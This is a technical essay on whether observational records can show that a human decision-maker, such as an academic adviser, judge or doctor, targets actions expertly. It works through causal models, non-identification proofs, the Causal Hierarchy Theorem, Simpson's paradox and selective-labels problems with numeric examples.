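The proof leaves out the recorded features, X, "without loss of generality", and Schechtman and colleagues describe this as a setting in which the human does not follow the algorithm's recommendations. An example without recorded features is enough to refute the claim that the data always show whether the human targets actions well. A university that has recorded features will still want to know whether they would help answer that question.

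In a footnote, Schechtman and colleagues suggest adding a coin toss X and multiplying the equations for both A and Y by it. When X = 1, both models are unchanged. When X = 0, the human never acts and the outcome is always bad. M1 and M2 still have the same joint distribution of X, A and Y.

However, this version breaks the minimality assumption in both models, because the new arrow from X to Y is unnecessary. X is always 1 for students with a nomination, and students without one have a bad outcome whatever X is, so X gives no further information about Y once we know A.

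The simplest fix is to multiply only the equation for A by X. For example, X might indicate whether a student's grades meet the scholarship threshold, and the adviser nominates nobody below it. Each remaining arrow then represents a real effect of one variable on another, and the two models still produce the same data. The actions with X = 1 and U = 1 are expertly targeted in M1, but no actions are expertly targeted in M2.

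We can also let success rates depend on X, whether or not the action does. For example, A could follow its original equation while a nominee without a strong case wins with probability 1/2 when X = 1 and 1/4 when X = 0. M2 then fits the data if its nominees win with probability 5/6 when X = 1 and 3/4 when X = 0. M2 only has to match the frequencies at each value of X, so splitting the students into finer groups does not rule it out.

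### The human against a simple rule

The adviser produces 15 winners out of 24, while nominating everyone would produce 18 in M1 and 20 in M2. So here again, an expert by the definition does worse than a rule that always acts. Because that rule does better in both models, the example doesn't rule out using data to tell whether a human does better than an algorithm would.

In any model that fits this table, always acting does at least as well as the human. All 15 good outcomes came with the action, so they would remain under a policy of always acting. The six students who were not nominated all had bad outcomes, so nominating them could not make things worse. Always acting therefore gives between 15 and 21 good outcomes, compared with the human's 15.

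A cost for acting changes this. Suppose each nomination costs 0.6 of a scholarship, perhaps in the time an adviser spends on the letter. The adviser's 15 winners from 18 nominations are then worth 15 − 10.8 = 4.2 scholarships in both models. Nominating all 24 students is worth 18 − 14.4 = 3.6 in M1 but 20 − 14.4 = 5.6 in M2, and nominating nobody is worth 0. The adviser therefore beats every features-only rule in M1 but loses to one in M2, and the records do not show which model is true. The same holds for any cost between 1/2 and 5/6. Going from the definition to practical superiority thus requires something that Proposition 3.1 does not include, here a cost.

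### How much the proof establishes

M1 and M2 show that, under the assumptions of Schechtman and colleagues, at least one distribution is compatible with both answers. One such distribution is enough to prove non-identification.

The proof does not show that every distribution can be produced by two such models. The joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables has three probabilities that can vary freely, but the tables in the proof vary only with p, and in all of them nobody has a good outcome without the action. The proof therefore does not cover a college whose records include even one student who did well without help, and the advising model had 80 such students out of 100.

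Some distributions do settle the question. If the human never acts, there is no action to be expertly targeted. If the human acts in every case, the targeting condition fails. Unfortunately, the minimality assumption also excludes a perfect adviser before anyone looks at the data. Such an adviser helps exactly those students who would otherwise do badly, so everybody does well. Each of these actions meets the definition, but an outcome that never varies is independent of everything, so a minimal model can have no arrow into Y.

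These exceptions are narrow. A more general construction proves the same impossibility for nearly every table, using two faithful models, but M1 and M2 as they stand do not prove this broader result.

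## Direct effect, common cause, or both

Schechtman and colleagues base their proof on the general fact that data on two associated variables alone cannot show whether one affects the other, whether they share a cause, or both. In their example, unusually, no case ends well without the action. The targeting model gives more ordinary probabilities: P(A = 1, Y = 1) = 0.36, P(A = 1, Y = 0) = 0.14, P(A = 0, Y = 1) = 0.28 and P(A = 0, Y = 0) = 0.22. So 72 per cent of cases with the action end well, compared with 56 per cent of cases without it. Two models with no expert targeting produce the same four probabilities.

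In the direct-effect model, the human has no private information and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act. A good outcome has probability 0.72 with the action and 0.56 without it. The model could describe an adviser who hands out timetables with nearby classrooms at random, if the shorter walk helps every student equally.

In the common-cause model, the action has no effect. U is 1 in half of all cases. The human acts with probability 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.1 when U = 0. A good outcome has probability 0.74 when U = 1 and 0.54 when U = 0, whatever the human does. U = 1 might mean that the student confides in the adviser. Such students usually leave with the timetable and tend to finish their coursework. The probability of both the action and a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.36, and the other three cells match as well.

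| | Targeting model | Direct-effect model | Common-cause model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes under the human | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Good outcomes if always acting | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Good outcomes if never acting | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Targeting gain | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage over the best features-only rule | +0.04 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Expertly targeted actions, out of 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

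A university that believed the targeting model would leave the choice to its advisers. If it believed the direct-effect model, it would give the timetable to every student. If it believed the common-cause model, it could stop making these timetables and expect no student to do worse.

All three models are faithful. In the common-cause model, the only independence is between A and Y given U, which the graph implies. The other two models have none. Assuming faithfulness therefore doesn't help to choose among the three.

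### Every table fits a model without expert targeting

A model with a binary U and no recorded features has seven free probabilities: one for U, two for the action and four for the outcome. The table of A and Y has only three. This suggests that many different models fit the same table, but doesn't prove it, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and the definition of expert targeting adds further inequalities.

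One half of the proof is short. Any distribution of X, A and Y can be written as

P(x, a, y) = P(x) · P(a | x) · P(y | x, a).

We can read this as a causal model in which nature draws X, the human acts with a probability that depends only on X, and the outcome follows with a probability that depends on X and A. Deleting any arrow that makes no difference makes the model minimal. The resulting model reproduces the data exactly and has no private information, so no action in it is expertly targeted.

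This works for every distribution, including one that a superb adviser produced. Records of X, A and Y can never confirm expert targeting, because they are always compatible with some model that lacks it.

### Nearly every table also fits a model with it

The other half needs a table in which all four combinations of action and outcome occur. The first split makes U = 1 rare among the cases without the action, makes good outcomes almost absent in that small group, and adjusts the remaining cases to keep the totals the same. Here are 1,000 cases from the table above, split this way. The last column gives a second split, which puts many good outcomes in the small group instead.

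| U | A | Cases | Good outcomes, first split | Good outcomes, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 180 | 180 |
| 0 | 1 | 250 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 279 | 231 |

Both splits give 360 good outcomes with the action and 280 without it, which matches the table. In both, the human acts in 250 of the 300 cases with U = 1 and in 250 of the 700 with U = 0. In the first split, acting raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.02 to 0.72 when U = 1 and from 0.62 to 0.72 when U = 0, so the human targets the 250 actions with U = 1 expertly.

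In the second split, acting when U = 1 lowers the chance from 0.98 to 0.72, so those actions do harm. Acting when U = 0 helps, but the human does it less often than when U = 1. Neither group of actions is therefore targeted, even though the human uses private information and the action affects the outcome. This split is also more realistic than the direct-effect model, in which the adviser tosses a coin, because its adviser listens to students and acts on what they say.

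For the general case, write q(1) and q(0) for the shares of good outcomes with and without the action. Let U be 1 in a share r of the cases with the action and in a smaller share s of the cases without it. With the action, the share of good outcomes is q(1) for both values of U. Without it, let the share be h when U = 1. The table then fixes the share when U = 0:

(q(0) − s·h) / (1 − s)

This is a valid probability if h is below q(0) and s is at most 1 − q(0). Choose h below q(1) as well. All three conditions then hold for actions with U = 1:

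- The action is effective because τ(1) = q(1) − h is positive.
- It is targeted because U = 1 is more common among cases with the action than among the rest, so the human acts more often when U = 1.
- It is heterogeneous because, without the action, cases with U = 1 do worse than those with U = 0, while with the action both do equally well. So τ(1) is larger than τ(0).

The recipe splits the cases by A first, but U comes before A in the causal graph. Bayes' rule converts the probabilities to the causal order without changing the joint distribution. For example, e(1) = r · P(A = 1) / P(U = 1). The resulting model is minimal because every arrow makes a difference. If A and Y are associated in the table, the model is also faithful, unless U and Y happen to be independent. A small change in h removes that independence.

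With recorded features, we can repeat the construction at each value of X. The assumed graph has no arrow between X and U, so P(U = 1) must be the same at every value of X. If X has finitely many values, it is enough to choose P(U = 1) below the smallest share of bad outcomes among cases without the action at any value of X. We then set s slightly lower still, which determines r.

In the first split, always acting would give 72 per cent good outcomes, more than the human's 64, so the construction so far shows only that the definition may or may not hold. For the human to beat every features-only rule, good outcomes must also be scarce in a second rare group, the cases with the action and U = 0. Suppose that U = 1 in 450 of the 500 cases with the action, and that 351 of those 450 and 9 of the other 50 end well. Suppose also that U = 1 in 50 of the 500 cases without the action, and that 1 of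 those 50 and 279 of the other 450 end well. The records look the same as before, but always acting would now give 48 per cent good outcomes and never acting would give 32 per cent.

The same device works for any table with four positive cells, if the two groups are rare enough and do badly enough. A human who acts at random can at best tie with the best rule, so such a table never shows whether the human outperforms that rule.

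### An arrow and a hidden common cause

The second split has the same causal graph as the first, with arrows from U to A, from U to Y and from A to Y. Even a university that knew this graph for certain could not use it to tell which split it was dealing with.

The do-calculus, a set of three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about data, explains why this graph is harder than the other two. Two of the rules bear on the effect of A on Y. One allows us to replace do(A = 1) with observing A = 1 if A and Y are d-separated once we delete the arrows leaving A. This condition holds in the direct-effect graph, so the effect there is 0.72 − 0.56 = 0.16. The other allows us to drop do(A = 1) if A and Y are d-separated once we delete the arrows entering A. This condition holds in the common-cause graph, so the effect there is 0.

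When an arrow and a hidden common cause both connect A and Y, each deletion leaves one path open, so neither rule applies. Conditioning on the recorded features X does not change this, because it closes only the path through X. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) report in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the do-calculus is complete, which means that an effect is not identified if no sequence of the rules derives it from the data and the graph.

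They also give a pair of models with this graph. In the terms used here, U is a fair coin, and the human always acts when U = 1 and never when U = 0. The outcome is good with probability 1/4 when the human acts at U = 1, and with probability 3/4 when the human does not act at U = 0. The models differ only in what happens when the action does not match U, which never occurs when the human chooses. The outcome is then always bad in the first model and always good in the second. The probability of a good outcome under do(A = 1) is therefore 1/8 in the first model and 5/8 in the second.

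Bareinboim and colleagues use the pair to show that a causal effect can remain undetermined, but it is also relevant to expertise. In the first model, every action is expertly targeted, and the human succeeds 1/2 of the time, while the best rule based only on the features succeeds 3/8 of the time. In the second, every action does harm, and never acting would succeed 7/8 of the time. The pair violates minimality, because U always equals A in the data and so adds nothing to A as a predictor of Y. The two splits of 1,000 cases illustrate the same point without violating minimality.

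### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

These examples are instances of a much more general result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers. The first is about what we see, such as how often students with a given timetable do well. The second is about what would happen if we intervened. The third is about what would have happened to the same cases under a different action, such as whether a student who did well would have failed without help.

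For a given model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. If the second layer collapsed to the first, researchers could answer every question about interventions from passive records alone. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that the layers do not collapse for almost all structural causal models.

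Each group of models that agree on all three layers can be represented as a point in a finite-dimensional space of probabilities. "Almost all" means that the points where any collapse occurs have measure zero in this space, just as a line drawn on a square has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero probability of landing on such a point. Exceptions do exist, and Ibeling and Icard point out that in a fully deterministic model, experiments are enough to answer every question in the third layer.

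For every model, without exception, there is another with the same observational distribution but different results under some intervention. If the observed variables are associated, the proof constructs a second model in which they all depend on a single hidden variable and none affects another. If they aren't associated, it adds a dependence that doesn't show in the data.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the method with doctors who prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In the example, only patients with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure, and the drug helps these patients but harms others. About 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients. Overall survival is about 44 per cent under the doctors' choices, but would be 25 per cent if everyone were treated and 40 per cent if no one were.

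They then replace the treatment in the equation for survival with the hidden factors that lead a doctor to treat or not, so each patient's outcome stays the same. The data on symptom, treatment and survival don't change either, but in the new model the drug does nothing and the doctors' choices don't matter. This substitution works on any model, because the action is always a function of its causes.

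The targeting gain and the human's advantage both compare the observed average with averages under do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), so they are questions about the second layer. The theorem guarantees that the data leave some fact about interventions undetermined, but it doesn't identify which one. The explicit constructions are still needed to show that the data leave these two quantities undetermined, as well as expert targeting, which also refers to the unrecorded U.

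Ibeling and Icard give a version of the theorem that doesn't depend on a choice of measure. They prove that the set of cases in which experimental results determine the answers to all third-layer questions is meager. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points of the set in it.

The concept matters because it limits what statistical tests can verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound and, when it is true, accepts it with a probability that approaches one. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, and a meager set contains no open set except the empty one. So even someone with unlimited data from every possible experiment could not verify that a collapse had occurred. They too find that a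 collapse never occurs at the step from seeing to doing.

Merging categories in the records doesn't avoid the problem either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for models whose variables are coarser than those of the underlying system. A college that merged its twenty headings for advice into two would face the same gap between observing what follows its advice and knowing what the advice causes.

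### More cases and better predictions

An accurate predictive model does not solve this problem. Suppose a machine-learning system perfectly estimates the probability of a good outcome from X and A. For the table above, it predicts 0.72 with the action and 0.56 without it, which is correct in the targeting, direct-effect and common-cause models. A test on held-out cases would give the same score in all three, however many cases it used.

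A flexible system could instead fit entire causal models to the data. All three models fit equally well, so the system needs another criterion to choose between them. If it chooses the model with the fewest parameters, it will select the direct-effect model, which needs three probabilities, while the common-cause model needs five and the targeting model needs seven. It would then report that the human has no expertise for every table of A and Y.

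Recording more features moves part of U into X. But as long as some private information remains unrecorded, the same constructions apply at each value of the enlarged X.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a lower bound on the error that remains when a learner must choose a model from observations alone. They measure error as how often the chosen model is wrong about an intervention. Suppose two candidates fit the data perfectly and disagree on 30 per cent of interventions. Any model the learner chooses must disagree with at least one of them on at least 15 per cent of interventions. The learner's expected error in the worst case is therefore at least half the largest disagreement between candidates. If that disagreement concerns combinations that never occur in the data, like an action against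 U in the coin example, more observations do not lower this bound.

Their experiment shows how little we can learn from a perfect test score. They trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which ink colour varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited one digit in a picture, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape in 26 per cent of edits, exactly as often as labels based on colour did.

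Khanzadeh and colleagues propose to resolve such disagreements by intervening. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate models, performs an intervention for which the models predict different results, and discards those that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until no permitted intervention within a set cost limit would distinguish the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model then correctly predicts the result of every such intervention. For the image networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

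It matters that the truth is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a component on which every candidate relied, certificates covering interventions on that component could be false without warning. Twenty random checks refuted 69 per cent of those certificates. The procedure also edits the same picture repeatedly, whereas an adviser cannot rerun a student's term with a different timetable. A college could compare averages across students. Giving everyone the timetable would distinguish the three models above, because 60, 72 and 64 per cent of students respectively would have good outcomes under them, but the true model might still be one that nobody had thought to list.

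### How much information is missing

The theorem shows that observational data leave some questions about interventions open, but it does not measure how much they leave open. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures this in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that could supply the answers about interventions to someone who already knows the observational distribution exactly.

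One of his constructions has a root variable, a first layer of m variables that copy it, and a second layer of m variables. Each second-layer variable is 1 only if the root and all the first-layer variables connected to it are 1. In the data, every variable equals the root, so the records are all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. But setting a first-layer variable to 0 forces the second-layer variables connected to it to 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

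There are m² possible connections, and observational data cannot reveal whether any of them is present. With m = 10, the system has 21 variables and 100 possible connections. If each connection is independently as likely to be present as absent, a learner with unlimited observations identifies all 100 correctly with probability at most 2 to the power −100, no better than guessing. Ten experiments that each reveal an exact distribution would determine which connections are present.

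This construction has no hidden common causes, and it is hard because nobody knows the graph. Emadi shows that if the noise terms are independent and every combination of values occurs, knowing the graph shrinks the gap to a constant, however many variables there are. Knowing the graph doesn't guarantee this when there are hidden common causes. In another of his families, which has 2m variables, someone who knows the graph among the observed variables is still missing about m bits.

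The advising problem is of this second kind. It has only one action and one outcome, but Emadi notes that the gap can be unbounded even for a fixed number of variables, unless the possible mechanisms and noise distributions come from a fixed finite list. Nobody has such a list for how students respond to advice. The average effect of a timetable could take any value in an interval and still fit the same table.

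## How private information hides the effect of acting

A student's trouble with walking affects both how well the student would do without help and how much nearby classrooms would improve the term. When the private information is u, the probability of a good outcome without the action, under do(A = 0), is b(u). Acting changes that probability by τ(u), so the probability of a good outcome with the action is b(u) + τ(u).

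The definition of expert targeting restricts τ but not b, so an adviser can meet it whether the students who gain most would otherwise have done badly or well. But b strongly affects the records, and it can make good advisers look useless or harmful.

### One observed difference, two unknown parts

Among cases with the same recorded features, compare the average outcome of those the human acted on with the average of the rest. The difference splits into two parts:

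E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0) = [E(Y(1) | A = 1) − E(Y(0) | A = 1)] + [E(Y(0) | A = 1) − E(Y(0) | A = 0)]

The first bracket is the average effect on the cases acted on. The second is the baseline difference, the gap there would have been between the two groups if nobody had acted. Both contain E(Y(0) | A = 1), the average outcome that the cases acted on would have had without the action. Nobody observes this number, and it cancels out of the sum because the first bracket subtracts it and the second adds it. If we guess it ten points too low, we overstate the effect by ten points and understate the baseline difference by ten points, so the total still matches the data.

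The targeting, direct-effect and common-cause models all give good outcomes in 72 per cent of cases with the action and 56 per cent of cases without it. They divide the 16 points differently:

| Model | Effect on those acted on | Baseline difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Direct-effect | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Common-cause | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

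When U is binary, the baseline difference is

(P(U = 1 | A = 1) − P(U = 1 | A = 0)) · (b(1) − b(0)).

The baseline difference is zero if the human ignores U, or if U doesn't affect how cases turn out without the action. In the targeting model, the human acts mostly when U = 1. Those cases do worse without the action, so the baseline difference is negative and the observed difference of 16 points understates the effect on the cases acted on.

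*Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a textbook chapter, instead splits the observed difference into three parts: the average effect on everybody, the baseline difference, and P(A = 0) times the gap between the effect on those treated and the effect on those not treated. The chapter calls the last part "heterogeneous treatment effect bias" because it distorts estimates of the average effect. This part is relevant to judging the human because it equals the targeting gain divided by P(A = 1). The targeting gain therefore contributes to the observed difference, but the other two parts are also unknown.

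### Help that looks like harm

Suppose half of a college's students are going through a crisis that no record mentions, such as a family emergency. Advisers act on 80 per cent of these students and on 20 per cent of the others. In a crisis, the probability of a good term is 0.5 with the action and 0.2 without it. For everybody else it is 0.85 with the action and 0.8 without. Among 1,000 students this gives, on average:

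| In crisis | Adviser acts | Students | Good terms | Good terms if nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 200 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| No | No | 400 | 320 | 320 |

The action helps both kinds of student, and the 400 actions for students in crisis are expertly targeted. The advisers add 125 good terms to the 500 that would have happened anyway. But the college cannot see the first or last column. It sees that 285 of the 500 students who got help had a good term (57 per cent), compared with 340 of the 500 who got no help (68 per cent). The effect on those acted on is 0.25 and the baseline difference is −0.36, so the observed difference is −0.11. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

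A college that took the 11 points as the effect of the advice might stop the programme, and 125 more students in every thousand would then have a bad term. But the same records would fit a college where advisers hand out the advice at random and it lowers every student's chances by 11 points, and that college would be right to stop the programme.

Better targeting makes the records look worse. The next table shows this for the same students and the same effects. The advisers always act on half of the students, and only their success in finding the ones in crisis changes.

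| Students in crisis who get help | Other students who get help | Observed difference | Good terms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +0.175 | 587.5 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.08 | 600 |
| 80% | 20% | −0.11 | 625 |
| 100% | 0% | −0.30 | 650 |

Advisers who choose at random do the least good, although they appear to do the most. Between the second and third rows, when help reaches about 68 per cent of students in crisis and 32 per cent of the others, the observed difference is exactly zero. Faithfulness assumes that this kind of cancellation does not occur.

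The trouble can arise even when advisers make no mistakes. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* gives an example in which ten cancer patients can have surgery or chemotherapy, and their doctor knows how many years each would live after either. Surgery for all ten would give an average of 5.6 years, and chemotherapy for all ten would give 5. The doctor picks the better option for each patient, five of each, and the average rises to 7.2. The surgery patients live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so surgery appears in the records to shorten life by 0.4 years. Surgery actually adds an average of 4.4 years for the patients who had it, because they would have lived only 2.6 years on chemotherapy. The records hide this benefit because the patients given chemotherapy live 4.8 years longer on it than the surgery patients would have.

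Schechtman and colleagues call it untenable to treat only the actions associated with good outcomes as helpful, because students at especially high risk may do worse than average even after an expert has helped them. A negative association can therefore arise either because the action hurts students or because advisers direct it to students in trouble.

### Students who were going to enrol anyway

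The baseline difference can also make the advisers look better at targeting than they are. In an example from Schechtman and colleagues, the action is recommending a schedule and the outcome is enrolment in the next term. Students who ask for advice about their schedule are more likely to enrol than other students whatever the adviser recommends, since someone who asks which courses to take next term usually plans to be there. Schechtman and colleagues call a factor like this request a nuisance confounder.

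An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Half of the students ask for schedule advice. Advisers recommend a schedule to 90 per cent of those who ask and 30 per cent of those who don't. Of those who ask, 95 per cent enrol, compared with 75 per cent of the others, and the recommendation has no effect on whether anyone enrols. In the records, 90 per cent of students with a recommended schedule enrol, compared with 77.5 per cent of students without one. The entire 12.5-point gap arises because the students who received a recommendation were already more likely to enrol.

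Like the crisis, the request is missing from the data, is known to the adviser, and affects both the action and the outcome, so the two look the same in the causal graph. The request in this example fails the definition of expert targeting only because τ(1) and τ(0) are both zero. It would meet the definition if, for example, some students asked because they could not find a combination of courses that let them graduate on time, and would leave if nobody found one for them. The recommendation would then help most where a student had asked for it, and an adviser who responded to requests would be targeting expertly. The college could not tell from its records which of these cases was true.

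It is also hard to say what counts as a request. Some students ask outright for a schedule, while others only mention that they are worried about next spring. Schechtman and colleagues point out that recognising the worry as a request arguably takes expertise, so a single variable can be both a nuisance confounder and private information. They regard the distinction as subjective and leave it out of their formal model.

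The line between X and U also depends on which data a college collects. If a booking form asked for the topic, an explicit request would be part of X, but the hint about next spring would still be in U.

### When the human only forecasts

Suppose the advisers in the crisis example only listed the students they were worried about, again 80 per cent of those in crisis and 20 per cent of the others, and nobody acted on the list. Of the listed students, 32 per cent would have a good term, compared with 68 per cent of the rest. Because nobody acted, this 36-point gap is entirely a baseline difference, and it shows that the advisers know something the records lack. Once the advisers act, the listed students' figure rises to 57 per cent and the gap shrinks to 11 points, so using their knowledge well removes most of the evidence that they have it.

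In the causal graph, a forecast Ŷ replaces the action, and no arrow runs from Ŷ to Y. Only the forks through X and U connect them. Conditioning on X closes the fork through X, so by the Markov condition any remaining association must come through U. This inference does not require faithfulness. Nuisance confounding is not a problem for a forecaster either, because a request for schedule advice is a good reason to predict that a student will enrol.

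Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use this reasoning to look for private information in forecasts. In their example, the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no:

Y = X + U + ε₁

X is uniform between −2 and 2, U is uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise is standard normal. An algorithm that sees only X does best by predicting X. The expert sees both X and U but uses them crudely:

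Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here sign is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and ε₂ is another standard normal noise term. The algorithm's mean squared error is 1/3 from missing U plus 1 from the noise, for a total of 1.33. The expert's is 1/3 from rounding X, 1/3 from rounding U and 1 from each of the two noise terms, for a total of 2.67. Forecasting zero every time would also give an error of 2.67. The best linear rescaling of the expert's forecasts reduces the error to 1.92, which is still higher than the algorithm's.

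Yet for any fixed X, a positive U tends to raise both the forecast and the outcome, so the two remain dependent. A second expert who ignores U and forecasts sign(X) + ε₂ also has an error of 2.67, but once X is fixed, this expert's forecasts vary only with the noise ε₂. The two experts are therefore equally accurate but can be distinguished by testing for dependence given X. In simulated samples of 1,000 cases, the test that Alur and colleagues propose detected the first expert's dependence 94 per cent of the time. The first expert's information is also useful, because adding a quarter of Ŷ − sign(X) to the algorithm's forecast lowers the algorithm's error from 1.33 to 1.21.

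Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider forecasts that inform decisions affecting the outcome, though they say such forecasts are common in practice. When the human's choice affects Y, the two can be dependent given X even if none of that dependence comes through U.

### When the decision hides the outcome

A college learns how each student's term went, but in some fields the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with naming this the selective labels problem in 2017. Bail is the standard example. When a judge denies bail, nobody observes whether the defendant would have appeared in court (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*).

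Let A = 1 mean that the judge releases a defendant, and Y = 1 mean that the defendant would appear in court if released. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants with the same recorded features, and 595 of the 700 (85 per cent) appear. The table of A and Y has four cells, but the court can fill only the two for released defendants. The other 300 are in jail, so the court cannot observe how many of them would have appeared.

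If the judge's private information is worthless, about 85 per cent of the 300 detained defendants would also have appeared in court. If it is good, the figure might be 40 per cent, and releasing everyone would result in 71.5 per cent of all defendants appearing instead of 85. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would predict 85 per cent in both cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this error in general terms. Such an algorithm estimates P(Y | X, A = 1), the chance of the outcome among people whom a human has selected, instead of P(Y | X).

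D'Amour describes lending data in which human officers approved or refused each loan, so repayment was recorded only for the loans they approved. Where an algorithm would have refused one of those loans, the repayment record showed who was right. Where it would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no record to check. Officers may also rely on unrecorded information, which D'Amour calls "intangibles", and this prevents an unbiased reconstruction of the missing outcomes from similar applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming, among other things, that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, an assumption that fails when the judge has useful private information.

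Bail decisions can involve both this problem and the earlier one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that judges also set the amount of bail, and that part of the debate over cash bail is whether it changes what defendants do. If it does, released defendants' outcomes depend partly on the judge's choice, and their records do not show how they would have behaved on other terms.

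In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers could check only in patients selected for a definitive examination. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) replaces the missing outcomes with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Such guesses may help in evaluating an algorithm, but they are a poor basis for judging the experts, because using them assumes that the experts' judgement is sound.

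An institution's routines sometimes reveal much of what a decision would otherwise hide about outcomes. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding and treated the decision to admit a patient as a forecast of a bad outcome. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit, but a specialist usually decided later whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure, so admission alone did not count as proof that it had been necessary. The researchers could also see whether patients sent home came back with bleeding within 30 days, but only if they returned to the same hospital system. A patient who went to a hospital outside that system could therefore be recorded as a correct discharge.

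## What a test of dependence can establish

Records of X, A and Y can show whether actions and outcomes are associated among cases with the same recorded features, though not whether a human targets the actions expertly. The testable condition is that A and Y are dependent given X, which a college can check without knowing anything about U. Schechtman and colleagues prove two results that connect this condition with expert targeting.

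Their Proposition 3.2 is that, assuming faithfulness, A and Y are dependent given X if some action is expertly targeted. This is because an expertly targeted action is effective, so the causal graph has an arrow from A to Y. Conditioning on X cannot block this direct path, so A and Y are not d-separated given X. Faithfulness then implies that they are dependent given X.

The argument needs only the arrow from A to Y, so under faithfulness, any action that changes anyone's outcome makes A and Y dependent given X, even if the action does harm or the adviser chose it by coin toss. Schechtman and colleagues therefore treat dependence as a screen that, with enough statistical power, detects every expertly targeted action but also detects others. If A and Y are independent given X, a college that accepts faithfulness must conclude that the action doesn't change any student's outcome.

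Proposition 3.3 goes from dependence to causes, and it does not need faithfulness. If A and Y are dependent given X, then at least one of two things is true:

- The action is impactful, which means that for some x and u, acting changes the probability of a good outcome in either direction.
- The action is non-algorithmic, which means that for some x, the private information changes the probability that the human acts.

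Schechtman and colleagues prove this from the graph. By the Markov condition, A and Y can be dependent only if an open path connects them. With X fixed, the only possible open paths are the arrow from A to Y and the fork through U. By minimality, every arrow present in the graph makes a difference in some case.

A direct calculation gives the same result without minimality. Suppose the action is neither impactful nor non-algorithmic. The probability of a good outcome is then some number g(x, u) whether or not the human acts, and the human acts equally often for each value of u. Knowing the action therefore reveals nothing about U, so

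P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = Σ g(x, u) · P(U = u | X = x),

where the sum runs over the values of u. The right side does not contain a, so A and Y are independent given X. If they are dependent, the supposition must be false.

### What dependence leaves open

The targeting, direct-effect and common-cause models produce the same data, so a test of dependence will detect it equally often in all three. But the action in the direct-effect model is only impactful, and the action in the common-cause model is only non-algorithmic.

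Even if a college somehow learned that the human uses private information and that the action affects outcomes, it would not know whether the action helped. In the second split of 1,000 cases given earlier, both are true, but the human acts most often in the cases where acting does harm. Dependence also does not show whether the action's effect varies between students, because a timetable that helps every student equally can produce dependence too.

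The two properties may also hold for different people. Suppose advisers at a college hand out timetables to first-year students by lottery, and the timetables help. With older students, the advisers give timetables mainly to those who confide in them, and the timetables do nothing. The action is impactful for first-years and non-algorithmic for older students, so both properties hold in the college, but no student receives an expertly targeted action.

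### When the effects cancel

Proposition 3.2 fails if the benefit of an action exactly offsets the disadvantage of the people who receive it. Suppose half of a college's students have an evening job that no record mentions. Advisers act on 80 per cent of these students and 20 per cent of the others. For students with a job, the probability of a good term is 0.475 with the action and 0.2 without it. For the others it is 0.7 with the action and 0.6 without it. Among 1,000 students this gives, on average:

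| Evening job | Adviser acts | Students | Good terms | Good terms if nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 190 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| No | No | 400 | 240 | 240 |

The 400 actions for students with a job are expertly targeted, and the advisers add 120 good terms to the 400 that would have happened anyway. But 260 of the 500 students who got help had a good term, and so did 260 of the 500 who got none, a rate of 52 per cent in both groups. The effect of 24 percentage points on the students acted on cancels the baseline difference of −24, so A and Y are exactly independent. There is therefore no dependence for a test to find, even with unlimited data.

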